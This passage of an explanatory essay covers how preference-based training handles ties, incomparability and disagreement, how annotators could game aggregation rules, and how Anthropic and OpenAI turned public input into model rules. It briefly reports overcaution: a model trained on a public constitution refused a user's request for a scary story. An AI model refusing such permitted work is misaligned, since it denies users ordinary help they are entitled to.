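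The versions also differed in size. Averaging or majority voting reduced the 5,475 toxicity ratings to 1,761 labels. The extended version of the study (2025) notes that requiring full consensus left fewer examples. If people agreed about toxicity as often as they did overall, only about 260 responses remained. A shortage of data may therefore partly explain the weak result for unanimity.

A less toxic model also doesn't necessarily represent the raters better. Men judged the same responses less toxic than women did, so a model that minimises toxicity suits some raters better than others. The scores came from one language model, which agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses. The study covered only two countries and one subject, and included relatively few conservatives and older people.

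### Losses with ties

Bradley-Terry has no outcome for a tie. Statisticians added one decades ago, and Chen and colleagues built two of their models into DPO. In the Rao-Kupper model of 1967, a response wins only if it seems better by more than a threshold α:

P(x beats y) = σ(Δ − α)

P(tie) = 1 − σ(Δ − α) − σ(−Δ − α)

Chen and colleagues set α to about 1.1, so that equally good responses tie half the time. A win label increases the reward difference, while a tie label pushes it towards zero. The Davidson model of 1970 has a different formula but a similar effect.

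Both versions used the tied translations without the quality loss seen in ordinary DPO, and they kept the model closer to its starting point. With the Rao-Kupper loss, the standard deviation of reward differences on new tied pairs fell from 13.2 to 1.3. Chen and colleagues also derive that an ideal policy keeps the starting ratio between two tied responses, so if a developer labels a and c as a tie, the ideal policy will still give a five times as often as c.

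Rao and Kupper introduced the threshold for judges who can't detect small differences, so it is sensible for responses that are nearly equal in quality. But an annotator torn between a candid and a comforting reply about a diagnosis can see the difference clearly, and labeling the pair a tie treats that annotator as indifferent.

The error appears when one reply improves slightly. Suppose training has given the candid reply x and the comforting reply y equal rewards, and correcting the helpline number in x adds 0.2 to its reward. Under Bradley-Terry, people would prefer the corrected version, x+, to x only 55% of the time. But if x+ and y start out equally likely, and training multiplies the probability of a response with reward r by e^(10r), x+ becomes more than seven times as likely as y. The model will then choose x+ over y 88% of the time, although the annotator still can't rank the two.

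Also labelling x+ and y as a tie doesn't solve the problem. The best Rao-Kupper fit to the two ties and the preference for x+ over x still puts x+ above y and y above x, as the Bradley-Terry model did earlier. It predicts that x+ beats y 45% of the time, loses 12% of the time, and otherwise ties.

Vote shares can cause the same error for a group. If annotators split evenly between x and y for deep reasons, correcting the number in x to produce x+ may not change any votes, but the model will predict a majority for x+.

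### Training on a preference graph

Graph direct preference optimization, or GraphDPO, trains on a whole partial order at once. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, draw an arrow from each response to every response that is worse. If s(i) is the reward that DPO implies for response i, the loss for that response is

−s(i) + log(e^(s(i)) + sum of e^(s(k)) over every worse response k)

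The loss for a response i is lowest when the model would almost always pick i from a set containing i and everything ranked below it. GraphDPO averages this loss over all responses that have something below them. *LEOPARD*, a method in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), interprets partial rankings the same way when it learns a reward function.

Incomparable responses have no arrow between them, so the loss never compares them directly, but it can still affect how they rank. In the running example, the only arrows go from a, b and c to d, and the loss is the three-term loss from the start of this section, divided by three. Every implied reward starts at zero because DPO measures changes from the starting model. If the model can adjust each response separately, the rewards of a, b and c rise equally, so their probabilities keep their starting ratios.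 If one reward fell behind, the loss would raise it faster than the other two, bringing the three back towards equality.

Liu, Sun and colleagues tested GraphDPO on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and programming (APPS). The model made eight attempts at each training problem, and automatic checks ranked the attempts. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

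| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.9 | 32.8 | 44.2 |
| DPO on the best and worst attempts | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| Best of the other methods tested | 91.3 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |
| GraphDPO with verified solutions added | 92.8 | 88.9 | 73.8 |

A method that forced all eight attempts into a strict order scored 3.6 points below GraphDPO on GSM8K. Inventing an order among equally correct answers therefore seems to hurt performance, at least on problems like these.

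The experiments provide less evidence about partial orders with more structure. Answers to mathematics problems were either right or wrong, so those graphs had only two layers. Programs were layered by the share of tests they passed, so two programs that passed different tests at the same rate shared a layer. Only 17.8% of programming problems produced three or more layers from the starting model's eight attempts. GraphDPO improved on the starting model by 16.8 points on problems with two layers and by 36.2 points on those with four or more, but this comparison doesn't show whether other methods would have gained as much.

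All the experiments used layers, which have the same weakness as the tiers in selective aggregation. In the diagnosis example, y is incomparable with both x+ and x, so it would have to share a layer with each of them, but x+ and x belong in different layers because x+ is better. GraphDPO's loss also works on graphs without layers, and a single arrow from x+ to x would describe this example correctly. But training on that arrow would raise the implied reward of x+ and lower that of x. If y's stayed the same, y would rank between them, which is the same error that tie labels cause. Liu, Sun and colleagues leave graphs without layers, and noisy human preferences, to future work.

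### Several reward functions

A developer can represent incomparability properly by keeping more than one reward function and applying the intersection rule to them. In the diagnosis example, one function could score candour and another comfort. Correcting the helpline number in the candid reply x raises its score slightly on both, so the corrected reply x+ beats x. But x+ still scores higher than y on candour and lower on comfort, so x+ and y are incomparable.

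Two functions are also enough for the partial order on which the five annotators agree:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second reward function | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Lower of the two | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both functions put d last but disagree about every other pair. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) builds on this representation, which economists developed in the early 2000s. Its method lets the expert answer that two options are incomparable and learns a reward with several dimensions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also recommends several utilities, and calls current alignment "flawed from the start" because annotators generally have to state a preference. That complaint is fair for most annotation forms, though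 Christiano and colleagues let people say they couldn't compare two clips.

Combining different qualities into one signal can make training less effective. In the study by Ali and colleagues, people found 20.8% of emotionally aware responses toxic. Training on toxicity comparisons alone reduced toxicity by 0.243. Pooling them with comparisons of emotional awareness reduced it by only 0.159 and did not significantly increase emotional awareness.

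### Choosing a response from the set

Learning a separate reward function for each group can describe a disagreement accurately, but it doesn't determine how the model should respond. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) notes this problem and trains the policy to maximise the lowest expected reward of any group, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. This follows the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which gives priority to whoever is worst off.

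In the table, max-min favours b, which guarantees a reward of 2 under both functions. An even mix of a and c would guarantee the same expected reward. But adding 2 to every score in the second row makes max-min favour a, because every response then gets its lowest score from the first function, which scores a highest. Comparisons don't reveal such constants, so the developer can't use them to determine which answer is right. Max-min requires judging how well off each group is, as well as deciding that the worst-off group should come first.

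A weighted sum doesn't depend on such constants, but someone has to choose the weights. If the first function gets more than half the weight, a wins, and if it gets less, c wins. At exactly half, a, b and c tie, so b never wins outright. *MPO* (2025) shows that max-min is equivalent to a weighted sum that always uses the weights that give the policy the lowest score.

Another option is random dictatorship, in which the model picks an annotator at random and gives that person's favourite response. Kim and colleagues show that each response's share of the output then equals the share of the population that favours it, but they assume that everyone has a complete ranking. Annotator 4 has two unbeaten responses, a and c, and annotator 5 has a and b. Neither annotator has chosen between their two, so the method needs an extra rule. If that rule is a coin toss, the model gives a 40% of the time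 and b and c 30% each.

Giving everyone an equal chance seems fair for questions of style, but is much harder to defend when a rare response could do serious harm. If 1% of annotators want a model to explain how to make a weapon, then under random dictatorship the model would do so about ten thousand times in a million such requests.

A developer can also postpone the choice until the model is in use. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) fits a small personal reward model to each annotator and selects a jury of these models. When a user asks something, the language model writes several responses, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks one. The developer can inspect the votes and change the rule without retraining the language model. Freedman mainly uses instant runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first-place rankings, because adding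 a near-copy of a response doesn't change the result. In a test with simulated annotators from different centuries, both the jury's make-up and the voting rule could substantially change the outcome.

The jury preserves disagreements between people, but not the incompleteness of each person's ordering. Each personal reward model assigns every response a number, so a juror based on annotator 4 would rank c against a and b even though annotator 4 could not.

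### Presenting several views or asking the user

Sometimes a model can avoid picking a side. It can describe several views in one response, which researchers call Overton pluralism when the response covers the whole range of reasonable views. It can also ask what the user wants. For example, the reply about the diagnosis could begin gently and offer the survival figures. The annotator torn between candour and comfort may well prefer this to either original reply.

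Formally, the developer has added a fifth response, e, to the set. If all five annotators prefer e to a, b and c, even the intersection rule selects it, and the disagreement about the other three no longer matters. This works only if annotators agree that e is better. Some may find a survey of opinions evasive, or think that a frightened patient shouldn't have to answer a question first, so the developer should include such responses in the comparisons rather than assume everyone will accept them.

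A response that covers several views also requires deciding which views are reasonable, which comes first and how much space each gets, and those decisions can be as controversial as the original question. Some alternatives can't be combined. A reply that contains both a short and a long answer is long, so it doesn't satisfy people who wanted a short one.

Asking the user works best when the choice affects only that user. It doesn't help with "nosy" preferences, which concern what models do for other people, such as the view that no model should explain bomb-making. In that case the model has to either provide instructions or refuse, and describing the arguments on both sides without giving the instructions is still a refusal.

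An AI agent working alone may have nobody to ask. If it has to decide whether to delete a file before a deadline, waiting for an answer means keeping the file. A developer can make waiting the default where mistakes would be hard to reverse, but must justify that default because it favours the people who want the file kept.

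## Can annotators gain by misreporting or withholding comparisons?

An annotator who wants a model to behave in a certain way may bring it closer to that behavior by misreporting their ranking. A rule for combining orderings is strategy-proof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting, and few rules are. Letting annotators leave pairs blank gives them another way to influence the result, because a pair left blank strategically looks the same as one left blank by an annotator who finds the two options incomparable.

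### A lie and a silence

Standard preference training ranks responses by Borda count. In the running example, if gaps count as half-wins, a's win rates against the other three responses add up to 2.1, b's to 2.0 and c's to 1.9, so a wins.

Annotator 2, whose true ranking is b over c over a over d, would prefer b to win. This annotator already ranks a below b and c, but can lower a's total further by claiming that d is also better than a. That lowers a's win rate against d from 100% to 80% and its total to 1.9, so b wins. Reinforcement learning magnifies the change. If a and b start out equally likely and training favours high rewards as strongly as in the earlier examples, the model gives option a nearly four times as often as b when the annotator answers honestly. When the annotator lies, the model gives b more than three times as often as a.

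Annotator 2 could instead leave a against d blank. The effect of that depends on how the developer counts gaps:

| Gaps count as | Totals for a, b, c with honest answers | With a against d left blank | With d falsely ranked over a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-wins | 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 (a wins) | 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 (a and b tie) | 1.9, 2.0, 1.9 (b wins) |
| Nothing (dropped) | 2.08, 2.00, 1.92 (a wins) | 2.08, 2.00, 1.92 (a wins) | 1.88, 2.00, 1.92 (b wins) |
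| Losses | 1.8, 1.8, 1.6 (a and b tie) | 1.6, 1.8, 1.6 (b wins) | 1.6, 1.8, 1.6 (b wins) |

If the developer counts missing comparisons as losses, withholding a comparison works as well as misreporting it. If the developer ignores missing comparisons, withholding one has no effect when all annotators agree about the pair, but it can still change the result when they disagree.

Other annotators can misreport in response. With half-wins, c wins if annotator 3 then ranks both a and b below d. Response d, which everyone considers the worst, now wins 20% of its comparisons.

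Under the intersection rule, annotator 2 removes the ranking of a over d by staying silent, because that ranking needs all five annotators. The group still leaves a and b unranked, but the silence can help b if the developer trains only on the agreed comparisons. In those comparisons, b and c each still beat d, while a no longer beats anything. If the model can set each reward separately, training raises the rewards of b and c and leaves a's unchanged. The model then favours b and c over a, as annotator 2 wanted.

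### Leaving out, adding and reversing comparisons

Kruger and Terzopoulou (2020), in *Strategic Manipulation with Incomplete Preferences*, distinguish three ways to misreport an incomplete ranking. An annotator can reverse a comparison, omit a true one, or add one they don't hold. The paper studies scoring rules, which give each option points for its position in each annotator's ranking and add them up. Such a rule resists a type of misreport if that type can never raise the score of an option the annotator prefers relative to the score of one they like less.

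Cumulative scoring, for example, resists manipulation by omission. A response that beats nothing gets 0 points, and any other response gets one point plus the points of everything it beats. With honest answers, a and b tie on 10 points and c has 9. If annotator 2 leaves a against d blank, a loses one point, but b loses two because its score depends partly on a's. Response a then wins, so the omission backfires. Annotator 2 can still make b win by falsely ranking d over a.

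Kruger and Terzopoulou prove that if a scoring rule prevents annotators from gaining by omitting comparisons, and by at least one of adding or reversing them, it must always tie all options. They also find a rule that prevents gains from both adding and reversing comparisons, but it ties all options whenever everyone's ranking is complete. The impossibility result needs only cases in which one sole winner replaces another, so it doesn't depend on how annotators compare sets of winners.

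Kemeny's rule, which selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons, isn't a scoring rule of this kind, and it withstands annotator 2's lie about d. But if annotator 2 claims to prefer c to b, the group ranking changes from a, b, c, d to c, a, b, d. Annotator 2 prefers c to a, so this lie helps them if only the winner matters.

Annotator 2 gains nothing if they judge the whole group ranking by how many pairs it orders differently from their own, because both group rankings differ on two pairs. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) uses this measure for voters with complete rankings. By this measure, Kemeny's rule is strategy-proof when there are three options. Lederer proves that no rule that treats voters equally and respects unanimous preferences is strategy-proof when there are five or more options and an even number of voters, or four options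 and a multiple of four voters.

Researchers disagree about how vulnerable Borda count is because they measure different things. Lederer uses the ratio of the number of pairs a voter gets right by lying to the number they get right by being honest, and finds that it has no upper limit under any scoring rule, since some honest voters get no pairs right. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth* (2026) measures a lie by the number of extra honest votes that would have the same effect. By that measure, Borda count is among the least manipulable rules when voters far outnumber options. In the running example, one more honest annotator with annotator 2's ranking would also have made b win, so the lie is worth no more than one extra honest vote.

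### Strategy-proofness when several options can win

The classic result on strategic voting is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. It concerns rules that use complete rankings to pick a single winner from three or more options. If every option can win and nobody can gain by lying, the rule is a dictatorship.

Pini and colleagues extend the theorem to incomplete rankings and sets of winners. To do so, they have to define when a lie pays. Their definition compares the winners under honest reporting with the winners after one annotator changes their report, and judges the difference by that annotator's true ranking. A rule is strategy-proof if every such change meets these conditions:

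- An option that stops winning was not worse than any option that wins both times.
- An option that starts winning is not better than any of the honest winners, and is worse than at least one of them.

They prove that if a rule is strategy-proof and every option can be the sole winner, some annotator always has a top choice among the winners. This is what a veto means when the rule outputs a set of winners. The proof shows that any such rule meets the conditions of their earlier theorem about sets of winners.

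The converse is false, because the intersection rule gives everyone this power and still isn't strategy-proof. Suppose again that annotators 1 (a over b over c) and 3 (c over a over b) are the only annotators. The unbeaten options are a and c. If annotator 1 leaves the comparison between a and b blank, b becomes unbeaten too. When the model picks among unbeaten responses at random, this lowers the chance of c, annotator 1's least favourite, from a half to a third. It lowers the chance of a by the same amount, so annotator 1 gains only if they value b above the average of a and c.

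The definition is strict enough to rule out some changes that no annotator would want. If a false report replaced winners a and c with b and c, annotator 1 would be worse off, but the change would still violate the definition because annotator 1 prefers the new winner b to c. The theorem therefore excludes more rules than it would under a definition based on annotators' real incentives.

An earlier definition of strategy-proofness had a similar problem. In *Strategic voting when aggregating partially ordered preferences* (2006), Pini, Rossi and colleagues give an example in which an agent who finds three options incomparable reports a ranking of them, which stops one option from winning under the intersection rule. The definition counted this as a failure of strategy-proofness, although the agent had no preference among the options and so gained nothing.

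### Exaggerating to a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that preference training inherits Borda count's incentive to misreport. If a developer fits a separate reward model to each annotator and averages the results, annotators instead have an incentive to exaggerate.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which a labeler gains by misreporting. Response x has features (1/2, 1/2) and response y has features (3/4, 0). Labeler 1 values only the first feature and labeler 2 only the second. On average they get 0.5 from x and 0.375 from y, so the developer should choose x. But if labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the apparent average for x falls to 0.25 while the average for y stays at 0.375, and the developer chooses y. Labeler 1's true reward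 rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and labeler 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

The paper proves that one strategic labeler can, in the worst case, make the result of such a method almost arbitrarily bad. With k labelers, any strategy-proof method in the worst case achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, or 2% with fifty labelers. The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, by which the only strategy-proof rules are those that follow one fixed labeler or choose between two fixed options.

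Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a rule that is approximately strategy-proof, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum-likelihood estimates):

1. Estimate each labeler's feature weights from that person's comparisons alone, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights. Because each weight has a margin of error, this gives a range of possible medians.
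3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians in that range.

Using the median limits what a labeler can gain by exaggerating, because moving an extreme value further out doesn't change the median. Suppose a third labeler joins the example and reports the same weights as labeler 2. Labeler 1 can still get y under averaging by claiming a weight of −3 on the second feature. With the median, the result is always the weights the other two labelers share, so labeler 1's report has no effect.

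With d features and n comparisons per labeler, the most a labeler can gain by lying is roughly proportional to

κ × √(d/n)

where κ is smaller when the labeler's comparisons cover the possible policies well. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this limit. The loss in average reward has two parts, roughly proportional to √(d/k) and k√(d/n). Adding labelers shrinks the former but increases the latter, so a developer who doubles the number of labelers needs about four times as many comparisons from each to stop the latter from growing.

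The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. Rewards must be linear in known features, and policies must be able to reach every combination of feature values within a box, so that more of one feature never requires less of another. The second assumption fails even in the example with x and y, because mixtures of two responses give only a line of feature values, and it would often fail for candour and comfort too.

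The median must also be close to the average, which isn't true when a minority cares intensely. In the earlier college-advice example, information about Pell Grants has a higher average value than the other content, but the median user prefers the other content no matter how many users the developer asks.

### Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship, which picks an annotator at random and outputs their favourite response, needs no such approximation. An annotator's report matters only if they are picked, and in that case reporting honestly gets them their favourite response.

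Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the rule is strategy-proof for alignment when utilities are linear in known features. They show that developers can usually build it into a single model whose random choices give each person the same expected welfare as the lottery. In the worst case, the loss of average welfare is unbounded, because the rule will usually follow a majority's weak preference over a minority's strong one. The loss was limited on four real datasets, covering kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems, but some people in the chatbot data did worse than they would have with a model that chose at random.

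Under the Bradley-Terry model, people sometimes pick the response they like less. In the same paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in ordinary RLHF, someone who answers this way always gains by acting more certain. At the extreme, this means always choosing the response they prefer, which is hardly dishonest. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that RLHF becomes strategy-proof if everyone does this.

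This seems to contradict the running example, in which annotator 2 gives definite answers and still gains by lying. The two cases differ in how the developer uses the rewards. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' setup, the trained model chooses between two options at a time. The pairs come from the same mix that annotators saw, and the rewards determine the probability of each choice. A false vote for d over a then makes the model choose d over a more often, which annotator 2 dislikes. But reinforcement learning concentrates on the responses with the highest rewards, so a false vote about a and d can decide whether a or b comes first. Wojtowicz and colleagues' result therefore applies less as training concentrates more strongly on those responses.

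### Paid annotators and organised groups

The case that annotators will manipulate training rests mainly on theorems and constructed examples like these. To plan the lie, Annotator 2 needed to know everyone else's ranking and the developer's rule, and paid workers usually know neither.

*Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (2011) finds that for most of the rules it studies, a voter who knows nothing about the other votes has no lie that might help and can never backfire. A lie could still help on average, but an annotator would have little basis for choosing one.

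Seeing few pairs also limits how a worker can manipulate the result. *On the Computational Hardness of Manipulating Pairwise Voting Rules* (Vaish, Misra and colleagues, 2016) proves that voters can manipulate any rule for pairwise comparisons if every option can win, even when voters may skip pairs. But the paper also describes a voter who can make candidate A win by comparing A with both B and C, but not if allowed to compare A only with C.

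A worker with an agenda may not need a clever strategy, though, because when each pair has one label, they can simply choose the side they want to promote. Each annotator behind Anthropic's HH dataset supplied nearly 1% of the comparisons on average, which is enough to matter on a narrow topic. Developers can check contracted workers with tests and questions with known answers, but *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that these checks aren't feasible for anonymous users. Carelessness is probably the larger problem in paid data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns that training can treat unstable answers as real differences in values, which distorts the rewards without anyone intending it.

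Organised groups commenting on public rules for a model are better placed to gain by misreporting. Their members care about the outcome, can agree on what to say, and may know how the developer will count the answers. Kruger and Terzopoulou allow for groups of any size with identical preferences, and note that one internet user can easily create several identities. Using a median offers little protection against duplicate accounts, because a group that supplies more than half of the accounts controls the result.

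Such groups can also block a change to the rules by staying silent. If the change needs 90% support and blanks count against it, eleven people in a hundred can stop it by not answering, and nobody can show that they were insincere. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that developers should choose incentives, sampling and aggregation rules together, with manipulation in mind. For public comments, that could mean verifying identities and assigning questions at random, so that a campaign can't choose where to concentrate its votes. Counting only the people who answer would prevent blocking by silence, but it would let a small, motivated group decide any question that most people skip.

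## How have developers turned public input into rules for models?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand people how AI models should behave. Both recruited their participants instead of inviting open comments, which makes it harder for an organised group to flood the process. But staff had to decide which statements counted, how much agreement was enough and how to merge different wordings, and each decision affected whose views prevailed.

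### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. A survey company recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults that matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. The researchers screened out people who hadn't read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without this filter had attracted spam.

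Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements without a vote by participants, leaving 275. For example, they rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to do so.

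A typical participant voted on about 38 of the 275 statements, or one in seven. Most missing votes are therefore for statements the participant never saw. A pass, by contrast, means the participant saw the statement but neither accepted nor rejected it.

### Between majority rule and the intersection rule

The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that Polis uses to find statements with support across opposing groups. Software first places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, using principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which the votes vary most. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into groups. In this experiment, it found two. The score of statement s is

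GAC(s) = product over groups g of P(agree with s, given membership of g)

where P is the estimated chance that a random member of the group votes "Agree". Under this definition, a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does, just as absolute majority counts gaps against an option. But when Huang and colleagues measured how polarised the votes were, one of their two measures treated passes as neutral. The same answer therefore counted as opposition for one purpose and as indecision for another. They published the votes but did not analyse which statements people tended to pass on.

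The number of groups determines how close the score is to majority rule or to unanimity. With a single group, the score is the share of people who agree. If every participant were a separate group, a statement would score 1 when everyone agreed and 0 otherwise, as under the intersection rule.

How people are grouped matters. Suppose a population has four equal blocks, made up of younger and older people in cities and in the countryside. In each place, all the younger people and 60% of the older people agree with statement s. Statement t has 79% support in every block.

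| Grouping | Score of s | Score of t |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| City and countryside | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Younger and older | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Every person separately | 0 | 0 |

The order of s and t depends on whether the software divides people by place or by age, even though nobody's vote changes. Polis groups people by their votes, not their demographics, so the division depends on which statements they voted on. If participants submit many statements about one dispute, Polis is more likely to divide people along it. Votes on other statements can therefore change the order of s and t, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

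Groups also count equally whatever their size, which gives members of a small group more influence. If one group contains a fifth of the participants and 28% of its members don't agree with a statement, the statement scores at most 0.72 even if everyone else agrees. That score was just too low for the constitution, so fewer than 6% of participants could have blocked a statement. Unlike under the intersection rule, no single participant had a veto.

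### How the researchers chose and merged the statements

The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, which put the cut-off score at 0.723. They wanted the two documents to be similar in length and density so that the training method, which they hadn't modified, would be more likely to work.

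This made the standard strict. A statement with 84% support in both groups would score 0.71 and be excluded. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the 275 statements failed. Some had little support in either group, such as "AI should have emotion". Others divided the two groups, so the constitution includes neither the statement that put the common good above individual rights nor the one that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

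Three researchers then merged similar statements by hand, settling disagreements by consensus. For example, they turned ten statements about objectivity into four principles. Merging prevents an idea from gaining weight just because many people submitted it. By contrast, the word "harmless" appears six times in Anthropic's existing constitution.

Merging statements can produce principles that nobody voted on. One principle combines three statements, which oppose making racist or sexist remarks, encouraging racism, and discriminating on race or sexual preference. If 85% of people agreed with each statement, as few as 55% might agree with all three. The overlap was probably much larger in this case, but the researchers didn't put the merged versions to another vote.

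Finally, Huang and colleagues reworded each statement as an instruction for choosing between responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The resulting constitution has 75 principles. They considered keeping every statement and using its score to decide how often training would draw on it, which would have preserved more information about support. Instead, they included some statements in the constitution and gave the rest no influence.

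### What changed in the trained model

The researchers trained one model on the Public constitution and another on Anthropic's existing one, which they called the Standard constitution. They kept everything else the same, including the random seed.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
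| Helpfulness (Elo points) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness (Elo points) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models are equally helpful and harmless. However, the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant, though only barely, and implies that raters would favour the Standard model about 53% of the time.

The Public model showed less bias than the Standard model in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, possibly because the Public constitution has a principle about disability and the Standard one doesn't.

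The Public model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group on OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with US opinion surveys. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions, in line with the public's principles about impartiality.

These tests don't directly measure whether the model follows its constitution. Some answers suggest that it does, perhaps too literally. The Public constitution favours the response that is "least scary", and the Public model refused a user's request for a scary story.

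The public supplied most of the statements and all of the votes, but the researchers controlled moderation, the cut-off and the wording. The resulting model was experimental, and Anthropic had no obligation to use the Public constitution in its products.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI started from an existing document, the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). A larger effort followed that August.

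OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and about a third of whom lived in the United States. Without reading the Spec, participants each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four responses to each, and explained their rankings. OpenAI generated three of the responses to represent different views and took the fourth from its GPT-4o model.

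To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking use it to rank the same responses. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it may seem. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec can be interpreted in different ways and that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation. Some of the model's agreement with people may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

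OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals:

- In the automated process, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and suggested changes to the Spec. OpenAI then selected the changes that brought the ranking model closer to the participants.
- In the other process, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. A model then judged whether participants' written explanations supported each change, opposed it or didn't address it.

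Like Kemeny's rule, the automated selection minimises disagreements, but it chooses among versions of a document instead of rankings. The researcher-led process has no explicit voting rule, but the researcher noticed some things that the automated process missed. For example, the researcher inferred that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI didn't ask participants to approve the proposals from either process.

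### Adopted, declined and deferred

The proposals then went through internal review, where OpenAI weighed them against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the survey couldn't reveal. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the research, gives examples of each outcome:

| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever the topic, if it doesn't exploit people's characteristics to manipulate them | Adopted |
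| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Declined because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred for more research and product work |

The adopted change clarified what OpenAI already allowed. Many participants supported tailored political content, but OpenAI rejected it. OpenAI deferred allowing erotica, although it also had wide support and matched the company's stated intentions. OpenAI could therefore veto changes, and the existing Spec stayed in place whenever it did.

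There is a reasonable case for such a veto, because participants judged individual responses. Someone who liked a persuasive message written for one voter hadn't necessarily considered the effect of millions of them. But OpenAI could have put that argument to the participants and asked again. OpenAI describes the lack of time for deliberation as a limitation and accepts that a largely automated process may not seem legitimate enough.

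*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a review of research, finds clear evidence that major AI companies have explored democratic input, but concludes that they don't seem to have adopted it meaningfully. That conclusion is fair for final decisions, although OpenAI's survey did change some of the Spec's wording.

OpenAI still presents the Model Spec as a document that changes with feedback. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a combination of background values and explicit rules, with a process for changing individual parts. It also lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

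### Crowd-written criteria

Rankings show which response people prefer but not why. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of reasons from OpenAI's survey. After ranking the responses to a prompt, participants rated six criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria. Other participants didn't see these added criteria, so each has only its author's rating.

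Language models removed criteria that were unclear, irrelevant, too subjective or self-contradictory, such as a request to be neutral and also take a side. About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained. The researchers released them in two versions that handle conflict differently.

CoVal-full keeps all the remaining criteria, including those that contradict each other. To score a response, it adds up the weights of the criteria that the response meets and divides by the highest achievable score. If n people rated a criterion, its weight is

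average rating × n^(1/4)

One person who writes a criterion and rates it 10 gives it as much weight as 16 people who give another criterion an average rating of 5. Both criteria get a weight of 10, because the average rating is multiplied by the fourth root of the number of raters, and the fourth root of 16 is 2. If eight people rate a criterion 10 and eight rate it −10, its weight is zero, the same as if nobody cared about it.

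CoVal-core removes conflicts among the criteria. Language models, with human review, reword negative criteria as positive ones and merge criteria that repeat each other. They then aim to keep up to four of the highest-rated compatible criteria, and about 95% of prompts end up with four. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

Two of their examples show what the core version leaves out. One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to cover only those advantages, while others wanted it to discuss gender equality or Islam. The core version requires the answer to mention gender equality but omits the other two requests, which partly favors one side of the dispute. Another prompt comes from a manager who wants to avoid hiring women without being sued. The core version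 omits two requests that appear in the full version, one for a clear moral objection and one for a neutral, non-judgmental tone.

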